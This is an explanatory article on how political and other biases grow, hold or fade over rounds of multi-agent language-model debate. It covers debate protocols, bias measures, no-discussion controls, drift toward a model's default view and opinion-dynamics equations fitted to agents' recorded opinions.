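# How bias strengthens or weakens over rounds of debate between AI agents

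## What debate rounds are and how bias is measured across them

In multi-agent debate, several copies of one large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. Each participant is called an agent, and a round is one cycle in which every agent reads earlier messages and answers again. An agent may also have a persona, an identity or opinion that its prompt tells it to hold. The technique spread from 2023 onwards, at first among engineers who hoped that agents would catch each other's mistakes. Researchers who simulate public opinion adopted much the same method at about the same time.

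Language models have biases. A model may favour certain political positions, prefer whichever of two answers it reads first, or rate its own writing above that of other models. When agents with such a bias debate for several rounds, the bias can grow, hold or fade. It is hard to tell which has happened, because the answer depends on how the debate was run and on what counts as an unbiased outcome.

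### Three ways to run a debate

In the most common arrangement all the agents speak at once. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set it out formally:

1. Each of N agents receives the question and answers it alone.
2. In the next round each agent receives the question again, together with the previous answers of every agent it can hear (its own included), and writes a new answer.
3. The agents repeat this for T rounds.
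4. A vote over the last set of answers, usually for the most common one, gives the group's decision.

With zero debate rounds (T = 0), the result is a majority vote among agents that have not communicated. This is a useful baseline because voting alone cancels some random error, and debate should improve on it. Designs also differ in which answers each agent sees. Each agent may see everyone's answers or only those of a few others, or a central agent may collect all the answers and write the updated one.

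Agents can also take turns within a round. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried both turn-taking and simultaneous answers in a system where agents discuss the quality of a piece of text. When agents take turns, later speakers have already read what earlier speakers wrote in that round, so the speaking order can influence the result. Simultaneous answers remove that influence. ChatEval does not instruct the agents to agree. The final result is the majority vote when they pick the better text, and the average when they give scores.

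All of this needs some initial disagreement, and with copies of a single model the usual source is the sampling temperature. A model writes by scoring each possible next word and then drawing one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). If two words differ in score by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other at a temperature of 1, about 7.4 times as often at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at 0.1. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies at 0.4 because at zero the copies would all write the same thing and have nothing to debate. In practice, some variety can remain even at zero. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o identical prompts at temperature zero, and the copies still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. Chan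 and colleagues also used zero, and relied on different personas to keep the agents' answers from being identical.

The round-robin conversation between personas is more like a panel discussion. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a language model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, then had the agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A randomly chosen agent opens. Each agent in turn receives its own life story, the topic and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. Before the debate and each time everyone has spoken, every agent rates its attitude to the topic from 0 to 10. The researchers keep these ratings out of the conversation history, so an agent sees neither the others' ratings nor its own earlier ones. They set the temperature to 1.0 for the conversation,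 so that debates vary, and to 0 for the ratings, to avoid adding noise to the measurement. Some debates include a third participant whose only instruction is that it is an American. Its ratings stand in for the model's default view, meaning the view in its output when it has no persona.

In the third arrangement, one agent judges and another criticises. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Judging with Many Minds* to compare two answers to the same prompt. The judge scores both answers and explains the scores. The critic reads this, objects, and gives its own assessment; its prompt encourages it to differ from the judge. The judge then keeps or revises its scores, and the exchange continues for up to three rounds. The judge's final scores decide the result without a vote. The higher-scoring answer wins, and equal scores make a tie.

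Round counts are hard to compare across studies. Taubenfeld and colleagues count each reply as an "iteration", so one round of a three-way debate takes three iterations. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, count 100 steps, but in each step one agent writes a short post and one other agent reads it, so each of the ten agents reads only about ten posts. Question-answering debates are usually much shorter. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses four rounds, following a pilot in which accuracy and the share of unanimous groups had mostly levelled off by the fourth round.

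### Debates that decide and debates that imitate

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of debate. Some debates are meant to reach a good and fair decision, such as which shares to buy. In others, the agents stand in for people, and the conversation should go as it would among those people. The same protocol can serve either purpose. For instance, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) uses simultaneous exchange to simulate a public argument over subsidies for electric cars. In each round, ten agents with one-sentence personas read the previous round's statements, write their own, and then fill in a questionnaire.

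In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) divides decision debates into those in which the agents revise a joint answer and those meant for oversight, in which the arguments help a judge who could not check the answer unaided. Qian's own experiments give committees of two or three agents questions of opinion, which have no correct answer, and measure only whether any agent changes its position, so they fit neither type.

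The purpose matters for measurement because a drift that would ruin a simulation may be welcome in a decision.

### What counts as bias

Bias here means a systematic lean away from a stated reference. An agent whose errors go in both directions and roughly cancel over many questions is unreliable but not biased. The reference needs stating because studies of debate use at least four different ones, not always explicitly.

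Bias can be measured against the correct answer when it is known. Mathematics and multiple-choice tests have correct answers, and Chuang and colleagues chose their 15 topics so that the truth was known, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy and whether the sky is blue on a sunny day.

Bias can also be measured as a departure from even treatment of two options. A judge comparing two essays, for example, should not favour one because of its position or the model that wrote it. Okawa measures self-preference this way, as the tendency of agents running a given model to favour that model's output. Even treatment is sometimes hard to define. Okawa's investment experiment measures bias as the percentage of a portfolio that the agents put into American shares. American companies make up a large part of the world's stock market, so an even-handed portfolio would not hold the same amount in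 every country. The percentage alone therefore cannot show how biased the agents are, but it can show whether their bias changes from round to round.

In simulations, the reference is often the persona. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call an agent aligned to the extent that its expressed opinion matches the one it was given, and call the loss of that opinion during discussion "alignment drift". The reference can also be human behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare their agents with social scientists' findings about real partisans, who tend to grow more extreme when they talk among themselves (the echo chamber effect). By that standard, simulated partisans who grow more moderate when they talk among themselves fail to match human behaviour.

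These references can give conflicting results. For example, an agent whose persona says that global warming is a hoax may accept after some rounds of conversation that the warming is real, as agents tended to do in the experiments of Chuang and colleagues. The agent has then become less biased relative to the facts but more biased relative to its persona. It has also become a worse model of a person who resists the scientific consensus, which is why Chuang and colleagues treat the shift as a limitation of such simulations.

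The paper defines "bias" as the average of the agents' final opinions on a scale from −2 to 2, which implicitly treats neutrality as the reference point. When the claim under debate is false, the average falls well below zero as the agents come to reject it, so the "bias" grows in magnitude while the agents become more accurate. A reader who doesn't know this definition will wrongly conclude that the agents became less accurate.

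### The measures

The simplest measure is the agent's own report of its attitude, as with the 0-to-10 ratings above. A single rating is unreliable because a model may tend to agree with whatever statement it reads. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore have each agent grade six statements about car subsidies from 1 to 7, three in favour and three against. They reverse the sign of the grades for the statements against and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. An agent that gives 7 to every statement in favour and 1 to every statement against scores 1, while an agent that gives all six statements a 7 scores 0.

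A researcher can instead have an outside model rate what the agents write. Chuang and colleagues use a separate language model to place each agent's comment on their five-point scale, and checked its ratings against those of people. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its stance, do the same for one text in favour of the proposition and one against, and compute

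opinion = similarity to the text in favour − similarity to the text against,

which they treat as an opinion between −1 and 1. A score of this kind depends partly on the two reference texts, and Probine and colleagues test how much.

Ratings of agents' replies and agents' reports of their own positions measure different things. Qian collects both, records the option each agent currently picks, and has an outside model rate each reply without seeing the agent's own label for it. Telling the agents to be friendly or hostile changed how much agreement they expressed far more than which option they picked. A study that scored only the tone of the replies could therefore report that disagreement had fallen sharply when hardly any agents had changed their pick.

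A more indirect way to measure bias in judges doesn't require a correct answer. Ma and colleagues change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two answers or a remark that most people prefer one, and count how often the verdict stays the same. A judge can do well on this measure and still be consistently wrong.

All of these give a value for one agent or one verdict. To describe a group one needs a summary, and the two usual ones are the average lean and the dispersion. The average lean in round t is

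m(t) = [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + x_N(t)] / N,

where x₁(t) is the opinion of the first agent in that round, and so on. Okawa uses this with only two possible opinions, −1 and 1, so that m(t) runs from −1, when every agent has chosen one option, to 1, when every agent has chosen the other. Dispersion is how far apart the agents are, and is usually their standard deviation: the square root of the average squared distance from m(t).

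### Agreement can hide a lean

Suppose five agents start a debate at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Their average lean is 0, and their dispersion, the square root of the mean squared distance from that average, is √(1.6/5), or about 0.57. After some rounds, all five stand at 0.5. Dispersion has fallen to zero because they now agree completely, but their average lean has risen to 0.5. If neutrality is the reference, a group that had no bias on average is now biased. Someone who measured only dispersion would miss this change and judge the debate a success.

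The same five agents could have ended with different opinions. The table also shows the mean displacement, which is the distance between each agent's first and last opinion, averaged over the agents. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use this measure alongside dispersion.

| Final opinions | Average lean | Dispersion | Mean displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
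| −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

When the group has split into camps, the average lean is still 0, and only the dispersion shows the split. When the agents have swapped sides, both group measures are the same as at the start, even though four of the five agents have reversed their opinions. To measure reversals directly, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also report sign retention, the share of agents that finish on the same side of neutral as they began. It is 40% when everyone ends at 0.5, because only the agents that started at 0.4 and 0.8 have stayed on their side.

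These numbers don't explain the movement. If each of the five agents had adopted the group's average, they would all have ended at 0 rather than 0.5. Perhaps the agents on the positive side influenced the others more, or perhaps the model itself is biased towards 0.5 and would have drifted there anyway.

### The no-discussion control

To test whether debate itself changes the agents' answers, researchers use a no-discussion control, in which the same agents are questioned over the same number of rounds but never see one another's responses. This control is necessary because models often change their answers when simply asked again, and those changes could be mistaken for an effect of debate. Hao and colleagues took questions on which their five agents had disagreed and told each agent to reconsider without showing it the others' answers. The agents changed their answers in 37% of cases.

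Comparing dispersion only before and after discussion can overstate or understate the effect of the discussion. In the car-subsidy simulations, each population started with a dispersion of 0.47. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ended at 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without it, so their drop from 0.47 is not evidence of persuasion. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended at 0.34 with discussion and 0.60 without it. Discussion kept this group from spreading out, and the before-and-after drop of 0.13 is only half of the 0.26 effect.

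How influential the other agents appear depends partly on the design of the control. Hao and colleagues found that about 9% of answers changed when the prompt neutrally asked the model to answer again, and about 17% when it explicitly asked the model to reconsider. A control worded more mildly than the debate will therefore make the other agents look more influential than they are. Memory also affects the comparison, and in the control of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues the agents still see their own earlier opinions, as they do in the discussion. But they no longer write statements, and putting a position into words might itself harden or soften it. The difference between the two runs therefore includes any effect of writing statements as well as the effect of hearing other agents' views.

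A debate also adds a lot of text to the prompt, which may itself affect agents' answers, so Bertalanič and Fortuna use controls to test for this. In one control, agents revise alone, seeing only their own last answer. In another, they receive the same kind of material as in a debate, but from agents working on unrelated problems. If agents change their answers as often after reading irrelevant reasoning as after relevant reasoning, the content of the arguments probably did not cause the changes. The test is imperfect because reasoning about a different problem may still contain useful arithmetic.

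Chuang and colleagues included a version of the control in their 2023 experiments. Their agents kept their personas and starting beliefs but reported their opinions ten separate times without interacting, and these reports also tended to move towards the established facts.

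## How debating agents drift toward their model's default view

The agents in Chuang and colleagues' study drifted even without interacting, so the other agents cannot have been the only cause. The most likely source is the language model that all the agents run on. A persona is only text in the prompt, and if that text comes to influence an agent less, the agent's answers should move back towards the model's default view.

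### Convergence on established facts

Chuang and colleagues gave ten agents running GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, starting opinions spread evenly from −2 to 2, with an average of 0 and a dispersion of 1.49. They worded each of their 15 topics both as a false claim (global warming is a conspiracy) and as a true one (it is real). The agents moved towards the truth under both wordings. By the end, the average opinion was −1.33 on the false claims and 0.52 on the true ones, and dispersion had fallen to 0.60 and 0.66 respectively.

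When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, their average opinion fell from 2 to −1.3, even though the group had no dissenter to persuade the rest. When the statement was worded to be true instead, ten agents that all strongly denied global warming moved less, from −2 to −1.2.

The gap between −1.33 and 0.52 suggests that something besides the facts was at work. Suppose that two tendencies simply add up: a pull towards the truth of size a, and a reluctance to agree with any claim at all, of size d. Then

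−a − d = −1.33 and a − d = 0.52,

which gives a of about 0.9 and d of about 0.4. The reluctance varies a lot by topic, however. On common-sense topics the two averages were −1.16 and 1.18, almost mirror images, whereas on science topics they were −1.70 and 0.60. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to refute misinformation more than it teaches them to endorse truths. That would fit the pattern, since the science topics include a well-known conspiracy theory and a claim about the colour of the sky is not something that people often need to debunk.

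A blunter prompt kept the agents' opinions apart but did not fully stop the drift. When Chuang and colleagues told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else, the dispersion of opinions on the true claims stayed at 1.52 and the average opinion stayed near 0, but on the false claims the average still fell to −0.90.

The model had presumably learned the accepted answer on all 15 topics in training, so its default view was much the same as the truth. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents move towards the truth or towards whatever the model tends to write.

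### Partisans and the agent without a party

Researchers can distinguish drift toward a model's default view from drift toward the correct answer by using topics on which the model has a lean but the facts don't settle the answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the four national problems on which Republicans and Democrats differed most in a 2023 Pew survey, and had agents rate how serious each one was. In the main experiment, a Republican agent and a Democratic agent debated with an American agent that represented the model's default view. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different life stories for the agents and averaged the ratings. They used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B.

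The American agent's average rating hardly changed during the debates, and the partisan agents' ratings moved towards it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the American agent leaned Democratic, and the Republican moved more than the Democrat. On illegal immigration, it favoured neither party, and both partisans moved towards the middle. In the GPT-3.5 debates, no partisan's average crossed the American agent's on any topic. The largest changes came in the first cycle, when each agent had spoken only once, and ratings changed little after the third.

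In the transcripts, agents more often concede points than change sides. In one debate on climate change, a Republican agent named Andrew first warns that the proposed remedies would cripple the economy. By the end it is open to a solution that balances both sides, but it still insists that illegal immigration is the more pressing problem.

Being outnumbered does not seem to fully explain why the Republican moved. If the Republican started at 3, the American at 8 and the Democrat at 9, and all of them adopted the group's average of 6.7, the Republican would move the most, rising by 3.7 points. But the American would also drop by 1.3 and the Democrat by 2.3, and the American agents in the experiment held steady. Taubenfeld and colleagues also ran debates without the American agent, so that neither side had a majority, and the partisans still shifted towards the model's default view. With Mistral,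 only the partisan further from the default moved much.

Pairs of Republican agents also grew more moderate when they talked only to each other. This suggests that Republican agents drift not just because the model may write better arguments for Democrats than for Republicans.

### Retraining the model

All of this is still a correlation between where the default view lies and where the partisans end up. To test for a cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the default view itself and ran the debates again. The procedure had four steps:

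1. They wrote ten neutrally worded questions about politics, such as how the country should handle border security, and had the model generate 90 more like them.
2. They gave an agent a Republican life story and collected 20 answers to each question at a temperature of 1.0, which made 2,000 answers.
3. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these answers, which means that they continued its training so that it became better at predicting the next word in them. This took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.
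4. They repeated the debates with the original life stories, now running on the retrained model.

After the Republican training, all the agents, including the Democrats, rated climate change, racism and gun violence as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers shifted the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged.

This is stronger evidence than the original drift. Only the model changed, so the personas, topics and debate format cannot explain the difference in results. Retraining in general does not explain the shift either, since the same procedure with opposite answers never pushed the ratings in the Republican direction.

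One weakness of the test is that the training questions covered race, climate and immigration, so the model learned Republican answers on some of the topics the agents later debated. Agents on the retrained model could therefore give different ratings before the debate began. The experiment shows that a model's default view affects the opinions its personas express, but it is less conclusive about how much of the movement from round to round comes from that view.

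Taubenfeld and colleagues also varied the strength of the training. Their method keeps the model's original weights (the numbers that determine its output) fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In another variant, they added preference training, which teaches the model to favour a Republican answer over a Democratic one. The table gives the American agent's rating of racism in the last round of the debate, along with scores on two standard tests of general ability: HellaSwag, for common-sense inference, and MMLU, for knowledge and problem-solving.

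| Version of Mistral 7B | Racism rating (0–10) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 83.6 | 59.0 |
| Next-word training, rank 16 | 5.1 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| Next-word training, rank 64 | 4.3 | 81.2 | 56.3 |
| Next-word training, rank 128 | 2.5 | 79.7 | 54.3 |
| Next-word training, rank 256 | 1.9 | 73.8 | 48.6 |
| With preference training, rank 8 | 0.4 | 81.4 | 57.0 |

With next-word training alone, larger shifts in opinion came with larger losses of ability, up to about ten points on each test. A model that has lost ability may also be worse at playing its persona, which could explain the shift. But preference training moved the rating almost to the bottom of the scale while lowering scores by about two points on each test, so loss of ability is unlikely to be the explanation.

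Only Mistral went through this procedure, but a separate experiment on a related model had a similar result. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement that it is important. Agents that started in strong disagreement gravitated towards a negative position when they ran on the matching version, but not on any of the unmodified models in the comparison.

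### Three-party debates with an outside rater

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates with five somewhat newer models: Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5. They replaced racism with abortion as a topic and turned the broad topics into specific questions, such as whether a city should accept a factory that would bring both jobs and pollution. A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American each gave an opening statement, spoke in ten rounds and gave a closing statement. The partisans' task was to influence the neutral agent, which was instructed to listen to both sides.

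Mistral 7B, rather than the agents themselves, scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition about the topic. Mistral has its own political bias, as the previous experiment showed, but a constant bias would not make an agent's scores change from round to round.

The Republicans again moved the most, towards the other two agents, while the Democrats and the neutral agents mostly stayed near their starting scores. The neutral agents' scores were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. This pattern held on average, but on gun violence, the Republican running Llama 3.2 at first became more open to stricter laws and then turned more firmly against them. Some models also played the personas badly. DeepSeek R1's agents clustered together whatever their party, and Gemma's neutral agents sometimes took more extreme positions than its partisans. We can learn little about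 drift from a debate in which the personas barely differ at the start.

Speaking order also affected the scores. Bandaru and colleagues tried all six possible orders and found statistically significant differences in the average scores on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents tended to lean further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened the debate. The first speaker's influence would fade in this way if the model steadily pulled the agents toward its default view.

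In the main experiments, the neutral agent always spoke first, followed by the Republican and then the Democrat. This kept the partisans from setting the tone, but it gave the Democrat the last word in every round. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the first speaker at random, so their results are less open to this objection.

Bandaru and colleagues also compared debates that ended with an announced closing statement with debates that ended on an ordinary round. They measured the change at the end with a "reversion ratio":

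R = (average of middle rounds − final score) / (average of middle rounds − opening score).

A ratio of 1 means the agent returned all the way to its opening position, and 0 means it finished at its mid-debate average. A negative ratio means it finished further from its opening position than that average was.

Announcing a closing statement raised the mean ratio from 0.31 to 0.43 for neutral agents and from 0.07 to 0.09 for Democrats, but lowered it from −0.03 to −2.18 for Republicans. Bandaru and colleagues conclude that agents under pressure to commit themselves revert to their pre-existing views. For the Republicans, the pre-existing view cannot be the one in their opening statement, because a negative ratio means that they moved away from it. For example, a Republican that opened at 3 and averaged 3.5 in the middle rounds would finish at about 4.6 with a ratio of −2.18. The pre-existing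 view would have to be the model's own, which fits Bandaru and colleagues' report that the announcement moved Republicans towards the Democrats on every topic except climate change.

However, the Republican ratio is weak evidence of the size of the final move and better evidence of its direction. The formula divides by the distance between the opening score and the mid-debate average, which can be tiny. If that distance is 0.1, a further move of one point gives a ratio of −10, and one such value can dominate an average over four topics.

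### Other explanations for the drift

Partisan agents might also moderate because their personas fade as the conversation grows, because models are polite, or because repeated questioning changes their answers.

Personas fade even when nobody argues against them. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds in which the user only asked questions or set tasks. Over time, each model's answers became less like the character's and more like the answers it gave without a persona. Larger models lost less of the persona but still lost some. More recent models have the same problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) simulated students with ADHD on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5,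 in conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full persona during the conversation cut the rate of drift by 35–38%.

Fading personas may be one way agents are pulled towards the default view, since the default is what remains once a persona has gone. But fading probably doesn't fully explain the drift in political debates. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade gradually over dozens of rounds, while the partisan agents in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study moved most in the first three replies, when every prompt still included their life stories. Agents also seldom take on someone else's identity. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) found agents speaking as members of a nationality other than their own in about one of every 200 messages in collaborative discussions, and far less often in debates where they were told to stand firm.

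Politeness is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running a small version of Llama 3.2 held 362 debates under a neutral moderator and usually ended with very similar positions, though they were not told to reach agreement. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) describes agents as inherently agreeable and likely to come round to whatever statement is under discussion. A readiness to agree with any statement cannot explain the results of Chuang and colleagues, whose agents rejected false claims more strongly than they accepted true ones. A readiness to agree with other speakers remains possible, and it would explain why partisans converge. But two equally polite partisans should meet halfway, so politeness alone doesn't explain why one side tends to give up more ground, or why that ground changes after retraining.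 Most plausibly, politeness makes agents willing to move and the default view largely determines where they go.

Taubenfeld and colleagues did not run a no-discussion control, but repeated questioning alone is unlikely to explain the change in their agents' ratings. They set the temperature to zero and hid earlier ratings, so asking the same question again with nothing else changed should have given nearly the same number. The change must therefore come from the conversation that the agent reads before each rating. That conversation includes the agent's own speeches, though, and an agent might moderate its position just by writing several replies in a row. Separating this effect from the influence of opponents would require a control in which agents make their speeches alone.

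An agent's own earlier statements can also keep it from changing sides. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that no agent running GPT-6 Sol left its assigned side after arguing for it in an opening statement, but 47% did when the survey hid the agent's own remarks from it. Newer models may also hold their positions better under questioning than GPT-3.5 did. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that every agent with a firmly committed persona, on all five models they tested, kept its side through 20 rounds without discussion. When the agents could hear one another, only 60% of those running Claude Opus 5 did.

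A model's single answer before a debate does not always predict which way its agents will drift, so the pull of a default view cannot be the only influence on them. *Physics of Agents* (2026) followed groups of agents as they discussed political statements over eight rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, 30% of the groups leaned right at the start and 37% at the end, so a model that clearly leaned left at first drifted slightly to the right. The shift was small, and most groups still leaned left.

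GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are old models, and the five that Bandaru and colleagues used also have successors, so the size of the effect in these experiments should not be assumed to hold for current systems. Later work has measured the effect in newer models and with better methods. Probine and colleagues found that adding a pull towards a default view to their equations reduced the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Brockers and colleagues found that this pull explained more of the opinion change than any other single factor in all six of their models, although the two most capable models changed their opinions least.

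## Separating the influence of other agents from the default view

Both of these results come from equations fitted to the agents' recorded opinions. A single change of opinion doesn't show whether another agent or the default view caused it. The two causes can be distinguished over many discussions, because the influence of other agents depends on what those agents currently think, whereas the default view pulls towards the same opinion whatever the others think. Researchers therefore write an equation with one term for each possible cause and use a computer to find the weights that best reproduce the recorded opinions.

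### Averaging what others think

The simplest of these equations was meant for people. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) traces it to Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 applied standard results about random processes to social groups. At each time step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they can see, including their own:

z_i(t+1) = W_i1 z_1(t) + W_i2 z_2(t) + … + W_iN z_N(t).

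Here z_i(t) is agent i's opinion at time t, and W_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. For the whole group, z(t+1) = W z(t), where z(t) is the vector of opinions and W is the matrix of weights.

Suppose agent A starts at 1 and gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and B's a weight of 0.2, while B starts at −1 and weighs the two opinions equally. After one step, A is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 and B is at 0. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.6, and each later step reduces it to 30% of its previous size. They end up agreeing at about 0.43. This is a weighted average of their starting opinions in which A's has a weight of five sevenths, because B gives A's opinion more weight than A gives B's.

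DeGroot's equation predicts which opinion a group will settle on and how fast. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on groups of 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and each could hear from only some of the others.

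The agents came to agree, and the time their disagreement took to halve closely matched the theory. But the equation predicted their final opinions poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.32 on average. When the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, 32% of the predictions were correct, which is no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. With veganism, opinions drifted towards approval. The network of who hears whom affected how quickly the agents agreed, but the subject and the model largely determined what they agreed on.

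### Attachment to a first opinion

People who talk for a long time often still disagree, which DeGroot's equation does not allow in a well-connected group. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a term for stubbornness:

z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ_0 z(0), with λ_avg + λ_0 = 1.

The list z(0) holds the agents' first opinions. At each step, every agent gives weight λ_0 to its own first opinion and the remaining weight, λ_avg, to averaging. If λ_0 is 0, the equation is DeGroot's again. If λ_0 is 0.2, agents A and B from the example no longer agree. They settle at about 0.58 and 0.05, because each step pulls A back towards 1 and B back towards −1.

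He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fitted both equations to groups of five agents. They wanted a topic on which the models had no prior opinion, so they asked what kind of person someone called Noah is. After 20 rounds, the fitted weight on the first opinion ranged on average from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. Agents running DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's equation almost exactly. Averaging may therefore describe agents fairly well when their model has no view of its own, but the equation has a separate weight for every pair of the five agents, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit the data.

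Neither equation can produce a change of opinion in a group that starts out unanimous. If every agent is at −0.5, any weighted average of their first or current opinions is also −0.5. Yet Chuang and colleagues' ten agents all began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax and ended up rejecting the claim.

A similar failure appears in groups with mixed opinions. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents running Llama 3.2 discuss four policies for ten rounds, with starting opinions of −1, 0 or 1 on a scale from −2 to 2. In the runs without any deliberately biased agents, the average opinion rose by 0.66 on vaccine mandates, 0.78 on immigration and 0.77 on climate change. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation predicted a change of −0.05. The researchers chose its weights instead of fitting them, but other values of λ_0 would not have made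 the prediction much more accurate. When all agents hear one another and give everyone equal weight, averaging brings their opinions closer together without moving the group's average.

### Adding the default view

Probine and colleagues therefore add a third term:

z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b, with λ_avg + λ_0 + λ_b = 1.

The number b, between −1 and 1, stands for the model's default view on the topic. It pulls all the agents' opinions toward itself with strength λ_b, whatever their personas. Probine and colleagues also split λ_avg into λ_self, the weight on the agent's own current opinion, and λ_neigh, the weight on the average opinion of the agents it can hear.

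Their fit for Llama 3.1 on gun control gives λ_0 = 0.0383, λ_b = 0.2891 and b = 0.8513, which leaves λ_avg = 0.6726. Suppose that all the agents start at −0.5. They follow the same rule from the same position, so they stay together, and averaging has no effect on them. They stop moving at the opinion z* that the equation leaves unchanged:

z* = λ_avg z* + λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b.

Since 1 − λ_avg = λ_0 + λ_b, this rearranges to

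z* = (λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b) / (λ_0 + λ_b) = (−0.019 + 0.246) / 0.327 ≈ 0.69.

Each step leaves 67% of the distance to that point. The group's opinion goes from −0.5 to −0.11, 0.15, 0.33, 0.45 and, after five steps, 0.53. Measured from neutrality, the group's bias shrinks to 0.11 in the first step, then changes sign and grows to slightly more than its initial size.

By the same formula, a unanimous group becomes more biased if it starts on the same side as the default view but closer to neutral, and less biased if it starts beyond the default view. With these weights, a group that starts at 0.3 moves toward 0.79, while one that starts at 1 falls back toward 0.87. Two groups that start a full point apart still end up 0.12 apart, because a group's initial opinion makes up λ_0/(λ_0 + λ_b), or 12%, of its final position.

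### Thirty agents on a network

To estimate the weights, Probine and colleagues simulated social networks of 30 agents. The agents ran small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 or Qwen3 and discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. They posted one at a time in random order, and before each post an agent read up to ten earlier posts by agents it was connected to. For each pairing of model and topic, the researchers fitted the equations to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. Testing on separate discussions matters because adding terms nearly always improves an equation's fit to the data used to set its weights, even if the extra terms mean nothing.

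They also tried a term for homophily, the tendency to listen more to like-minded others. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by e^(−γd), where d is the distance between the two opinions and γ is the strength of the preference. With γ = 1, a neighbour whose opinion is one point away gets 37% of the weight of one with an identical opinion.

The table gives the estimated default view b and the share of the pull on an agent that comes from each of three sources, excluding the pull of its own current opinion. Each share is one of the weights λ_b, λ_neigh and λ_0 divided by their sum. The last column shows how much adding the default-view term to the Friedkin–Johnsen equation reduces held-out error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual average opinion, summed over the discussion.

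| Model and topic | b | Default view (%) | Other agents (%) | First opinion (%) | Error reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.35 | 78 | 21 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.40 | 51 | 49 | <1 | 25 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.57 | 92 | 4 | 4 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.68 | 89 | 5 | 6 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.85 | 87 | 1 | 12 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.60 | 78 | 11 | 11 | 88 |
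| Qwen3, climate | 0.54 | 66 | 33 | 1 | 56 |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.64 | 84 | 16 | 0 | 66 |
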